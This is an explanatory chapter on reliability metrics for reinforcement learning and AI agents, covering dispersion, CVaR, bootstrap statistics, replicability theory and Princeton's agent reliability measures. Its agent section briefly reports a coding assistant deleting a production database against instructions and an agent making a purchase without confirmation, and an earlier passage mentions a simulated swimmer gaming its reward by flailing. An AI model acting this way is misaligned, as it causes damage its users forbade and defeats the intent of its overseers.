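Suppose engineers train two algorithms ten times each and record the final scores.

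| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 90 nine times, 10 once | 70, 72, 74 and so on up to 88 |
| Median | 90 | 79 |
| Mean | 82 | 79 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 9 |
| CVaR at 10% | 10 | 70 |

A has the better median and mean, and B is better only on CVaR. A also looks perfectly consistent by IQR, because its failed run lies outside the middle half of the results. Any failure that affects fewer than a quarter of the runs may not show up in the IQR.

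A is still the better choice if the engineers can test every policy and discard the failed run, but B is safer for a system that retrains overnight and resumes operating immediately.

The comparison also depends on α. When α is 50%, both algorithms have a CVaR of 74, and at any higher percentage A is ahead. Chan and colleagues list several settings that users should report, including the length of the sliding window and the frequency of evaluation. They omit α, but users should report it too, because it determines how rare a failure can be and still dominate the result.

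### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) on simulated movement tasks, with 30 training runs of two million steps for each algorithm on each task. An automatic optimiser had already tuned the settings for final performance, so the 30 runs show how much the seed matters under well-chosen settings. They exclude the differences in code and settings that Henderson and colleagues had found. After training, the team tested the last policy from each run in 30 rollouts.

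SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training and were about equal. SAC beat TD3 on all five reliability measures for training, a difference the medians didn't show. But both did relatively poorly on the two reliability measures for finished policies.

For the second experiment, the team used existing data on four variants of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action. Each variant had played 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Not all of those reliability differences were statistically significant.

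Scores in different games are not comparable, so Chan and colleagues rank the algorithms within each task and average the ranks. They use a permutation test, which works for distributions of any shape, to check whether a gap between two algorithms could be due to chance. They pool the runs of both algorithms, repeatedly divide them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the gap in average rank each time. If the algorithms are equally reliable, the labels on the runs are arbitrary, so the real gap should be similar to the reshuffled ones. The p-value is the share of reshuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

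Comparing five algorithms in pairs takes ten tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Chan and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among the differences declared significant. The correction holds even when the tests are related, as they are here because each algorithm appears in four pairs. It is strict enough that if only one of the ten differences is declared significant, its p-value must be below about 0.0017. The number of reshuffles matters at that level because 1,000 reshuffles allow the p-value to be estimated only in steps of 0.001. The main text gives the number as 10,000, but the figure captions give it as 1,000.

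### Small samples, scaling and ranks

These tests cannot account for failures that never occurred in the sample. If algorithm A fails on one run in ten, five runs will miss the failure 59% of the time, and the estimated CVaR will be 90. Otherwise the worst run scores 10 and the estimated CVaR is 10, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once. The robot experiments use just enough runs to meet that standard, but the Atari experiments use far too few.

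Pooling 60 games helps to show whether IQN tends to be more reliable than Rainbow across games, but it helps much less with judging a single game. Ten runs can be split into two labelled groups of five in only 252 ways, so the two-sided p-value for a single game cannot fall below about 0.008, which is too high for a lone difference to survive the correction. Chan and colleagues rightly advise readers to examine each task separately. On HalfCheetah, for example, SAC was slightly less consistent across runs than its results elsewhere would suggest. But the Atari data are weakest for comparisons on individual games, because each algorithm has only five runs per game.

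Even average scores, which are easier to estimate than tails, can mislead with few runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, includes 20 runs on each of eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the confidence interval was narrower with three runs than with all 20, and a researcher who had only those three would have seen no sign that more were needed.

Variability tends to grow with performance, so Chan and colleagues divide their measures by the algorithm's range of scores during training, or by its median score when only the finished policy is available. This is sensible for comparing algorithms whose scores differ greatly. But if an algorithm's typical score doubles and its bad runs lose as many points as before, its measured variability halves, even though patients who depend on the medicine cart would see no improvement in its bad trips. Dividing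 by the median makes even less sense when returns are negative. The cart that never leaves the pharmacy has a median return of −20, which would make any positive spread negative.

Another weakness of average ranks is that they depend on which algorithms are compared. Suppose algorithm *a* beats *b* on one task and *b* beats *a* on another, so that both have an average rank of 1.5. If a third algorithm comes between them on the first task and last on the second, *a* stays at 1.5 but *b* worsens to 2, even though neither algorithm's performance has changed.

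A rank also shows only how an algorithm compares with the others tested. The most reliable of five algorithms may still fail far too often for use in a hospital, and a provider could not show that its system had reached the AI Act's "appropriate level" of robustness by ranking first among weak algorithms.

### Consistently bad agents

Low dispersion is desirable only if performance is also good. In *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks using several reward functions, with 25 training runs for each and 1,000 test episodes for each final policy. In MiniCAGE, a simulated network of 13 machines, one reward function gave the agent −1 when an attacker reached the main operational server and nothing otherwise. Agents trained this way had the lowest dispersion of the four groups, both over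 time and across runs, but they were the worst defenders, with an average of 2.77 compromised machines, against 1.29 for the best group. An agent with this reward gets fewer penalties as it improves, so it has less to learn from.

CVaR does not share this weakness, because it depends on how good the results are as well as how much they vary. In their worst 5% of results, the same agents had an average of 3.64 compromised machines, again the most of any group. Dispersion should be reported with a performance score, as Chan and colleagues do. *Active Predicting Coding* (2022), which introduces its own stability score, warns that poor agents can do well on it and also recommends reporting performance alongside it.

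The tail results also complicate the main conclusion of Bates and colleagues, that simple rewards produce better and less risky defenders. In their more abstract simulator, Yawning Titan, simple rewards for keeping every machine safe improved defence and reduced risk. In MiniCAGE, the best of these rewards reduced the average number of compromised machines from 1.41 under the simulator's standard reward to 1.29. But in the worst 5% of results the number was 3.11, compared with 2.02 under the standard reward. Attackers also hit the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. Bates and colleagues still consider these agents better aligned with the goals of defence because they confined most intrusions to ordinary users' machines, though a company that depends heavily on its operational server may disagree.

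### Harm that the reward leaves out

All seven Google measures are based on performance, which in RL means reward, so they miss anything important that the reward omits. In one task that Henderson and colleagues studied, a simulated swimmer can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, a problem that only a video revealed. Thirty runs that all learned to flail would be highly reliable by every measure across runs, even though none had learned to swim.

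Bates and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by counting compromised machines directly. In both simulators the reward depends on the state of the network at the end of each step, so it is unaffected if an attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step. The count includes these intrusions, but it requires complete knowledge of the network, which is available in a simulator and not in a real company.

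Another option is to apply CVaR to harm instead of reward. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends this for safety-critical tasks, with L standing for a cost such as a delay or a broken safety constraint:

CVaR_ρ(L) = E[L | L ≥ q_ρ(L)].

For costs, the average covers the upper end of the distribution, above the quantile q_ρ, because high costs are bad. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined five standard algorithms whose training limits the average cost per episode. On three simulated navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes exceeded that limit. In a hospital, the cost could be the number of people a cart bumps into, but someone would still have to decide whether a near miss counts and whether hitting a patient is worse than hitting a wall.

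### A price for inconsistency

Buyers may accept a somewhat lower average in exchange for more consistent behaviour. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose a formula that makes the trade explicit. They call the ability of a fixed policy to perform similarly in every rollout its reproducibility, and score the policy by a lower confidence bound:

LCB(π) = P_π − ασ_π,

where P_π is the average return, σ_π is the spread of returns, and the user chooses α. This α is a price, unrelated to the α in CVaR. If it is 3, the user will give up three points of average return to reduce the spread by one point. At 0, only the average counts.

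Flageat and colleagues compared SAC and TD3 with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the policy's parameters and move towards the versions that score well. They trained ten policies with each method and ran each one 256 times under several kinds of noise. When Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, started from random positions, SAC had an average return of 7,269, against 5,306 for evolution strategies. With α set to 2,000, the ranking reversed, and SAC scored 3,646 against 4,627 for evolution strategies.

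That threshold is extraordinarily high. SAC's returns in this test had a spread of only 1.7 points, and the ranking changes only if the user will give up roughly 1,300 points of average return for each point of reduction in spread. The case for evolution strategies is much stronger when noise affects the robot's actions. SAC's average lead is then somewhat larger, but its spread is 119, so the ranking changes if the user will give up about 20 points of average return for each point of reduction in spread. Flageat and colleagues are right that the user should choose α, because the choice is a value judgment and the formula makes it visible. But users need to know what a given α means in practice to choose sensibly.

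The measure of spread is a more serious problem. Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a result from the median, because a few outliers hardly affect it. But outliers may matter most for safety. The paper introduces its proposal with a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. If the good breakfasts are all equally good, the robot's MAD and IQR are both 0, and the formula gives it a perfect score for reproducibility.

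The same thing happens with the medicine cart. On the ramp, nine trips in ten return 8 and the tenth returns −12, so the MAD is 0 and the lower confidence bound is 6 for any α. The corridor always scores 5, so the formula ranks the ramp higher however heavily the hospital penalizes inconsistency. CVaR at 10% ranks the corridor higher, with 5 for the corridor and −12 for the ramp. The standard deviation, which Flageat and colleagues also tried, would at least reflect the spills.

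Flageat and colleagues also measure whether a policy behaves the same way each time, even when its return does not change. For a walking robot, they compare how long each foot touches the ground. Nurses might care more about this than small differences in return, since a cart that takes the same route every day is easier to avoid. But a policy can be perfectly reproducible and still break a safety rule every time, and Flageat and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not enforce any constraints.

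### How researchers have used the measures

Researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure stability, robustness and resilience in RL. In *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, Pullum (2022) examined 248 RL papers published up to 2020, of which 169 dealt with robustness, 76 with stability and only three with resilience. She found that several papers used "stability" and "robustness" interchangeably. Nearly nine in ten of the measures applied during training relied on rewards or scores. Thirty-five papers with quantitative measures did not specify what kind of change or disturbance the system was supposed to withstand.

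Pullum turned her results into a decision tree for choosing a measure by application and type of disturbance. The tree can suggest irrelevant measures. In her own example, a general control system in a changing environment, the suggestions include blood glucose response, which she has to rule out. She instead recommends mathematical approaches such as Lyapunov theory, which engineers use to prove that a system settles again after a disturbance.

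Researchers regularly use Google's measures, though many use only some of them. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) used the IQR and drawdown measures to compare stability within training runs. *Neetyabhas* (2026) used the IQR of differenced rewards on a public policy simulation and found that algorithms designed to account for uncertainty fluctuated more during training than ordinary ones. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, combined Google's rankings with measures specific to epidemics, and the order of the algorithms became more variable. General reliability evidently did not match usefulness for the task.

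Small changes to the method can undermine it. *Less is more?* (2025), another study of cyber defence, averaged the training curves of 25 runs and then calculated dispersion over time from the average. If the runs fluctuate independently, averaging reduces the fluctuations to about a fifth of their size, so the result describes a much smoother curve than any real run produced. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) introduces a "Learning Stability Index", the average squared change from one episode to the next. Unlike the Google measure, it does not correct for improvement, so an agent that gets steadily better receives the same score as one that gets worse at the same rate.

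None of the seven measures requires changing the conditions after training. In NIST's terms, they measure reliability under stated conditions, so robustness needs other tests. Prompted by the AI Act, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) developed robustness tests for agents that manage congestion in power grids. The tests simulate accidental and deliberate disturbances to the information an agent receives, while leaving the grid itself unchanged, and measure the effect on the agent's rewards and how well it recovers.

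Google no longer maintains the software for Google Research's *RL Reliability Metrics* (2019), and the archived repository was last updated in July 2023. The formulas are simple enough to use without the software. Princeton researchers have since devised consistency measures for language-model agents.

*A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, Harvard and others, makes the fullest recent use of the metrics. It applies all seven, with ten training runs and 100 rollouts. On a four-legged robot, PPO was more stable than SAC during training, but the robot walked more consistently after training with SAC. In the original experiments, SAC's strength had been its reliability during training, so its reliability does not carry over from one task to another.

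The chip-design task suits the measures well. Engineers use the agent's layout as a starting point and refine it by hand, so they want similar layouts each time. Across rollouts, PPO's scores had an IQR of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for DDQN, and its average score was also better. Similar scores do not guarantee similar layouts, but in this task consistent scores are close to what the engineers need.

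Uchendu and colleagues make a much broader claim, that reliability "signifies safety, accountability, reproducibility, stability, and trustworthiness", citing Chan and colleagues among others. The measures cover stability and reproducibility, but they bear on safety only to the extent that the reward reflects the relevant harms and the sample is large enough to contain them. They do not cover accountability, because an agent's scores cannot show who is responsible for its mistakes.

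## Repeatable results: the Atari 100k re-analysis and replicable algorithms

Google's measures describe how much an algorithm's results vary, which is different from how precisely its average score has been estimated. Researchers often show both as similar-looking bands around a training curve.

Algorithm A from the previous section scores 90 on nine runs in ten and 10 on the tenth, so its mean is 82 and its standard deviation σ is 24. The usual measure of uncertainty about a mean is the standard error, which is σ/√n after n runs. It falls from 7.6 points after ten runs to 2.4 after a hundred and 0.24 after ten thousand. The engineers then know the mean almost exactly, even though one run in ten still fails.

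Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO's runs failed. Neither the standard error nor a confidence interval revealed these failures, and the range within one standard deviation of the mean excluded them. The same range for algorithm A, 58 to 106, excludes the failure and includes scores that never occur.

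Tanaka and Mahmood propose measuring the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile scores as a percentage of a score range fixed for each task. If scores can run from 0 to 100, algorithm A gets 80%, although its interquartile range is 0. The fixed range also prevents an algorithm from looking steadier just because its typical score has risen, which can happen with Google's measures. But a failure that affects fewer than one run in twenty can still go unnoticed.

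### A hundred runs of each algorithm

Atari 100k is a benchmark for algorithms that learn from little experience. An agent trains for 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, and usually report the median over the games. Most researchers had used only three or five training runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five recent algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew random sets of runs, as small as those in the original papers, and calculated the median of each. This simulates what other laboratories would have found by repeating the experiments.

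The medians varied so much that some published comparisons were probably wrong. The algorithm OTR had a better published score than DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. More runs alone would not have corrected the comparison between CURL and DER, because the two were scored differently. CURL's developers reported its best result from ten evaluations during training, while DER's score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL.

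With few runs, the median is also biased, because the median of several noisy averages does not, on average, equal the median of the true averages. For SPR, another of the algorithms, the expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a version of its competitor DrQ.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on this benchmark require 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. They tested this by comparing SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised artificially. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Their study used at least 2,400 days of GPU time, which few laboratories could afford, so they also recommended statistics that work better with three to ten runs.

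### Better summaries of a few runs

Suppose an agent plays four games, with two training runs on each.

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

The mean is 1.4, which suggests an agent better than the average human, though only one run in eight beat the human score. To find the interquartile mean (IQM), researchers sort all eight scores, discard the lowest two and the highest two, and average the rest:

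IQM = (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.4.

A stratified bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty. For each game separately, it draws two runs at random from the two available, with replacement, so it may draw the same run twice. It recalculates the IQM, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In this example, the resampled IQM always lies between 0.3 and 0.6, while the mean can range from 0.3 to 2.5, depending on how often the 8.6 is drawn.

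On Atari 100k, these intervals contained the true value about as often as intended with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. For a single game, even 30 runs were often too few. The bootstrap only resamples existing results, so if five runs of algorithm A all happen to score 90, the interval starts and ends at 90.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows the fraction of runs scoring above each level τ:

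F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs),

when every game has the same number of runs. In the example, F(0.4) is 50% and F(1) is 12.5%. Profiles reveal differences that a single number hides. IQN, which Chan and colleagues found more reliable than Rainbow on many measures, had more runs than Rainbow above levels of about twice the human score, but fewer above lower levels.

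Another of their statistics, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, researchers had reported that UCB-DrAC was better than PLR, but UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR. The statistic does not measure the size of a win or loss. In the previous section's example, algorithm A beats algorithm B 90% of the time, although its one failed run loses by at least 60 points.

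Other researchers have adopted these tools. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the IQM with bootstrap intervals as its main metric, because a few very high scores can inflate a mean. This is a good reason to discard the highest quarter of the results, but discarding the lowest quarter is harder to justify when measuring reliability. Algorithm A's IQM is 90, as if it had never failed. An agent could drop to zero on six of the 26 Atari games without lowering its IQM, provided its runs on those games were already its lowest.

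Agarwal and colleagues offer the optimality gap as an alternative to the mean. It is the average shortfall from a target, and scores above the target cannot make up for scores below it, so it is closer than the mean to what a regulator would need. With a target of 1, the gap in the example is 0.55. Because the gap is still an average, it can hide one terrible run.

### Algorithms that return the same policy twice

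Instead of measuring variation after training, theorists have designed algorithms that provably limit it. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, and Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, independently applied to RL a definition that Impagliazzo and colleagues had introduced in 2022. An algorithm 𝒜 is ρ-replicable if

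Pr[𝒜(S₁; r) = 𝒜(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same source and r is the algorithm's internal randomness, such as its random seed. Both runs use the same r but gather fresh experience. In RL, the output that has to match is the policy, so two carts trained on the same ramp should choose the same action in every position.

Similar returns would not be enough, because policies with the same expected return can behave differently. Suppose the ramp is slightly wetter and the cart gets through 85% of the time. The ramp's expected return is then 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 12 = 5, the same as the corridor's. A cart that estimates the success rate at 84% will take the corridor, while one that estimates it at 86% will take the ramp and spill 15% of its loads.

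Rounding both estimates to the nearest 10% does not help, because they become 80% and 90%. The solution is to shift the rounding grid by a random amount, using r so that the shift is the same in both runs. The estimates then round differently only if a boundary falls between them, which has a 20% chance when the estimates are two points apart and the boundaries are ten points apart. To reduce that chance to 2%, the estimates have to be ten times closer together, which takes about 100 times as many trips. This is why the number of trips needed for replicability grows with 1/ρ². A coarser grid would require fewer trips but be less accurate.

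A policy depends on N such estimates, one for each combination of a state and an action. To keep the total risk of a mismatch below ρ, each estimate can have a risk of only about ρ/N, which requires about N² times as much data per estimate. The total therefore grows with N³, whereas ordinary algorithms need samples in proportion to N. For a cart with 100 positions and four moves, N is 400, so replicability multiplies the data by 160,000 if all other factors are equal.

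Karbasi and colleagues found that weaker forms of replicability require fewer samples. The number needed scales with N² if two runs need only have nearly the same probability of producing each possible policy, and with N if the policies only have to be similar. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies another weaker form, in which the result must come from a short list of policies, and shows that efficient learning is possible when the states can be listed in a table.

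All these N-based data requirements assume a simulator that can start the cart anywhere. A real cart has to explore, and it may explore different places in two runs. Eaton and colleagues adapted R-max, an algorithm that treats an action as worth trying until the agent has tried it often enough. They chose the required number of tries at random and used the same number in both runs, so small differences in the counts rarely matter. Their bound on the data needed grows with S⁷A⁷, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

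In *From Generative to Episodic*, Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced this to about S²A samples for tasks with few steps. For the cart, again ignoring other factors, the number falls from more than 10¹⁸ to 40,000, compared with about 400 for ordinary RL. They also proved that some extra samples are unavoidable when there are many more states than actions. The S²A algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation, and their faster version needs about S³A samples.

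The theoretical bounds may be too pessimistic. Eaton and colleagues tested their simulator-based replicable algorithm on a small grid with two goals, where an ordinary algorithm sometimes headed for one goal and sometimes the other. In 150 runs, their algorithm produced matching results with several orders of magnitude less data than the theory required.

Replicability would be useful under the AI Act, which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. If a provider retrains a cart with a ρ-replicable algorithm and the same r, the new policy will be identical to the old one with probability at least 1 − ρ, in which case the old test results still apply. This guarantee holds only if the environment has not changed, so it does not cover a hospital that retrains its cart after moving a wall. Like low dispersion, replicability is useful only if the policy is also good.

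### What learning theory promises about mistakes

Older guarantees concern how well an agent performs compared with the best possible policy. Δₖ is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent uses in episode k. On the original ramp, where the best expected return is 6, Δₖ is 1 for a cart that takes the corridor and 26 for one that stays in the pharmacy.

*Regret* is the sum of these gaps, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K. Theorists usually try to prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, so that the average gap shrinks towards zero.

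A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which the gap exceeds a tolerance ε fixed in advance. Hopkins and colleagues use a version that only requires a good policy at the end, so it doesn't limit mistakes during learning. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) introduced *uniform-PAC*, which applies to every ε at once and implies both PAC and regret guarantees.

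Two carts learn badly. One always takes the corridor. The other takes the ramp, except on trips whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), when it stays in the pharmacy.

| Guarantee | Always the corridor | Pharmacy on trips 1, 4, 9, 16, … |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret grows more slowly than K | broken: the average gap stays at 1 | kept: after 10,000 trips the average gap is 0.26 |
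| PAC with ε = 2 | kept: the gap never exceeds 2 | broken: the large gaps never stop |
| Uniform-PAC | broken | broken |

Uniform-PAC is the most informative of the three, but even it does not limit how bad a single mistake can be or rule out a disaster on the first trip. What counts as a mistake also depends on the rewards the designers chose. Under the original rewards, a cart that always takes the ramp has no regret, while one that avoids every spill by using the corridor is counted as making a mistake on each trip.

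These guarantees seldom apply to deep networks, partly because most of the bounds depend on the number of states, S. Hopkins and colleagues note that chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and a bound of S² samples would exceed 10⁸⁰. Deep RL works on such problems because a network generalises from positions it has seen to similar ones, but a proof needs assumptions about how the network generalises. *Unifying PAC and Regret* describes the realistic case, where the network cannot represent the true values exactly, as a "major long-standing open challenge".

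*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) gives replicable algorithms for problems where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state and action. Learning is then a form of regression with a single best solution, so two runs with enough data arrive at almost the same weights, and rounding makes them identical. A deep network's training problem has many local solutions, so two runs may end up with weights too far apart for any reasonable rounding to make them identical. In the paper's experiments, the same ideas made neural policies more consistent, but there is no proof of replicability for those policies.

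### Seeds and language models

Developers now use RL to train language models to reason. The model is the policy, a written solution is an episode, and the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its words. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points on small tests. One of these, AIME'24, has 30 questions, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

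They then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for the smaller tests. A small DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on AIME'24. Open-RS1, a version of it with further RL training, scored 28.9%, although its developers had reported large gains. DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%, was the only RL-trained version of that model to improve robustly across the tests. RL helped base models much more. Oat-Zero, for example, raised one from 64.3% to 79.4% on the larger MATH500 test. The paper's summary, that RL brings "only modest improvements", fits the DeepSeek versions better than the base models.

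The ten seeds measure variation between rollouts of one policy. Each published model comes from a single training run, so Hochlehnert and colleagues could show that DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from, but not that repeating its training method would produce a similar gain.

That takes repeated training, which is expensive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that researchers need 16 training runs per method to confirm a five-point gain and about 100 to confirm a two-point gain. The figures match a common rule of thumb,

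n ≈ 16σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the gain and σ is the standard deviation between training runs, here 5 points. *What Broke & Why* warns against substituting the variation between test questions or between training steps, which would give a meaningless number of runs.

Other studies report much smaller values of σ. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study that trained models to write code, reports a standard deviation over three seeds of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and up to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. If σ is 0.5, one run per method is enough to confirm a two-point gain under the rule of thumb. But three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be about 3 when the estimate is 0.5, and confirming the same gain would then take 36 runs per method.

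How much results appear to vary between training runs also depends on the metric. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained a model three times with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The model's average over six mathematics tests varied by 0.7 points, but its AIME'24 score varied by 2.3. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a modified version over three random seeds. The modified version scored higher on single attempts with only one seed, but it solved more problems within 256 attempts with all three. The second result is still limited evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, one of them would win on all three seeds a quarter of the time.

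Behaviour other than accuracy may vary more between training runs than accuracy does. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models to act or abstain and measured how much their behaviour depended on their reasoning. When the reward was for accuracy, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across three seeds. From one run alone, a developer could have concluded that the reward strengthened the link or that it weakened it. When the reward was for faithful reasoning, the effect was positive for all three seeds, but the variation between runs was still larger than the difference between the two rewards.

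Some engineers try to remove the variation altogether, which takes more than fixing the seed. When Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were barely correlated, because GPUs do not always do calculations the same way. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the problem to batching. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds up numbers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company's fix produced 1,000 identical outputs but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two RL training runs with identical curves.

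Identical reruns help engineers find bugs and let auditors check a developer's figures, but they repeat a single random draw, so they will reproduce a lucky result every time. A ρ-replicable algorithm meets a stricter standard because it has to return the same policy from fresh experience.

Many agents also cannot be rerun exactly. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation for verl, a software library for training language models, explains that an agent's calls to outside tools take a different amount of time on each run. This changes the order in which requests reach the server and how they are batched. Measuring how consistently such an agent behaves therefore requires many runs.

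## Princeton's reliability measures for AI agents

The software industry now uses "AI agent" to mean a language model that can act. A program called the scaffold gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and returns the results of each action until the model stops. In RL terms, the model and scaffold together are the policy, and one attempt at a task is a rollout.

Some agents that did well in testing have caused damage in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Developers usually test an agent by running each task once and reporting the success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this rate leaves out too much, including whether the agent would succeed at the same tasks again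 and how bad its failures are.

The Princeton team looked at what older industries require and found four recurring concerns. Flight-critical software must respond the same way every time (consistency). Car and aircraft makers test their products with failing sensors and in extreme weather (robustness). Nuclear engineers list thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each (predictability). Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (safety).

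Rabanser and colleagues think engineers' usual definition of reliability, which is close to NIST's, can't yet be applied to agents. An agent may encounter any web page or request, so nobody can state the conditions it has to work under, and people disagree about whether an agent has failed when it gets the right answer by unsafe means. In the meantime, Rabanser and colleagues offer twelve measures as a "working operationalization".

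The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and code. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and has to leave the booking database in the correct state. The team ran each task five times under normal conditions. They also tested the agents with paraphrased instructions, failing tools and altered data formats. The table gives the range of scores, averaged over both benchmarks, from the project's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Higher scores are always better.

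| Dimension | Measure | Question | Lowest and highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Do repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail? | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action types | Do runs use the same kinds of action? | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Do runs take them in the same order? | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Do runs take similar time and money? | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Does accuracy survive failing tools? | 0.81–1.00 |
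| | Environment | Does it survive new data formats? | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Does it survive paraphrased instructions? | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Does stated confidence match the success rate? | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Is confidence higher on successes than on failures? | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | How close is confidence to the actual result? | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | How many tasks involve no broken rule? | 0.67–0.99 |
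| | Harm severity | How mild are the violations? | 0.39–0.88 |

### Two agents that succeed half the time

For outcome consistency, the team calculates p̂ₜ, the share of runs of task t that succeed, and averages over the T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly.

Suppose two agents handle refund requests and each gets half of them right. The first always succeeds on the same half, so its true consistency is 1. The second has an even chance of succeeding on any request each time it tries, so its true consistency is 0. An airline could use the first agent and send the requests it can't handle to staff, but it couldn't do this with the second, which may fail on any request.

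τ-bench introduced a simpler measure, pass^k, which is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Its more flattering relative, pass@k, is the chance that at least one succeeds. The first agent gets 50% on both. With five attempts, the random agent gets 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5. Unlike C_out, pass^k gives no credit for failing every time.

Five runs can't split evenly, so the random agent does not score 0. On one task in 16, all five runs agree and the task scores 1. On five in 16, the runs split four to one, which scores 0.36, and on the other ten they split three to two, which scores 0.04. The average is 0.2. With K runs per task, an agent whose true consistency is C has an expected score of C + (1 − C)/K, so the lowest outcome consistency on the dashboard, 0.55, corresponds to a true value of about 0.44.

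The first version of the formula had a different problem. Princeton University explains that a mistake in the variance calculation gave a task a score of 0 unless all five runs agreed. In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores of 30% to 75%. Under the old formula, each score is the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is a harsher but still meaningful measure.

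An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. In the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, an agent with 12.9% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest with an agent that has 79.2% accuracy. Like the dispersion of RL training runs, consistency means little without a performance score.

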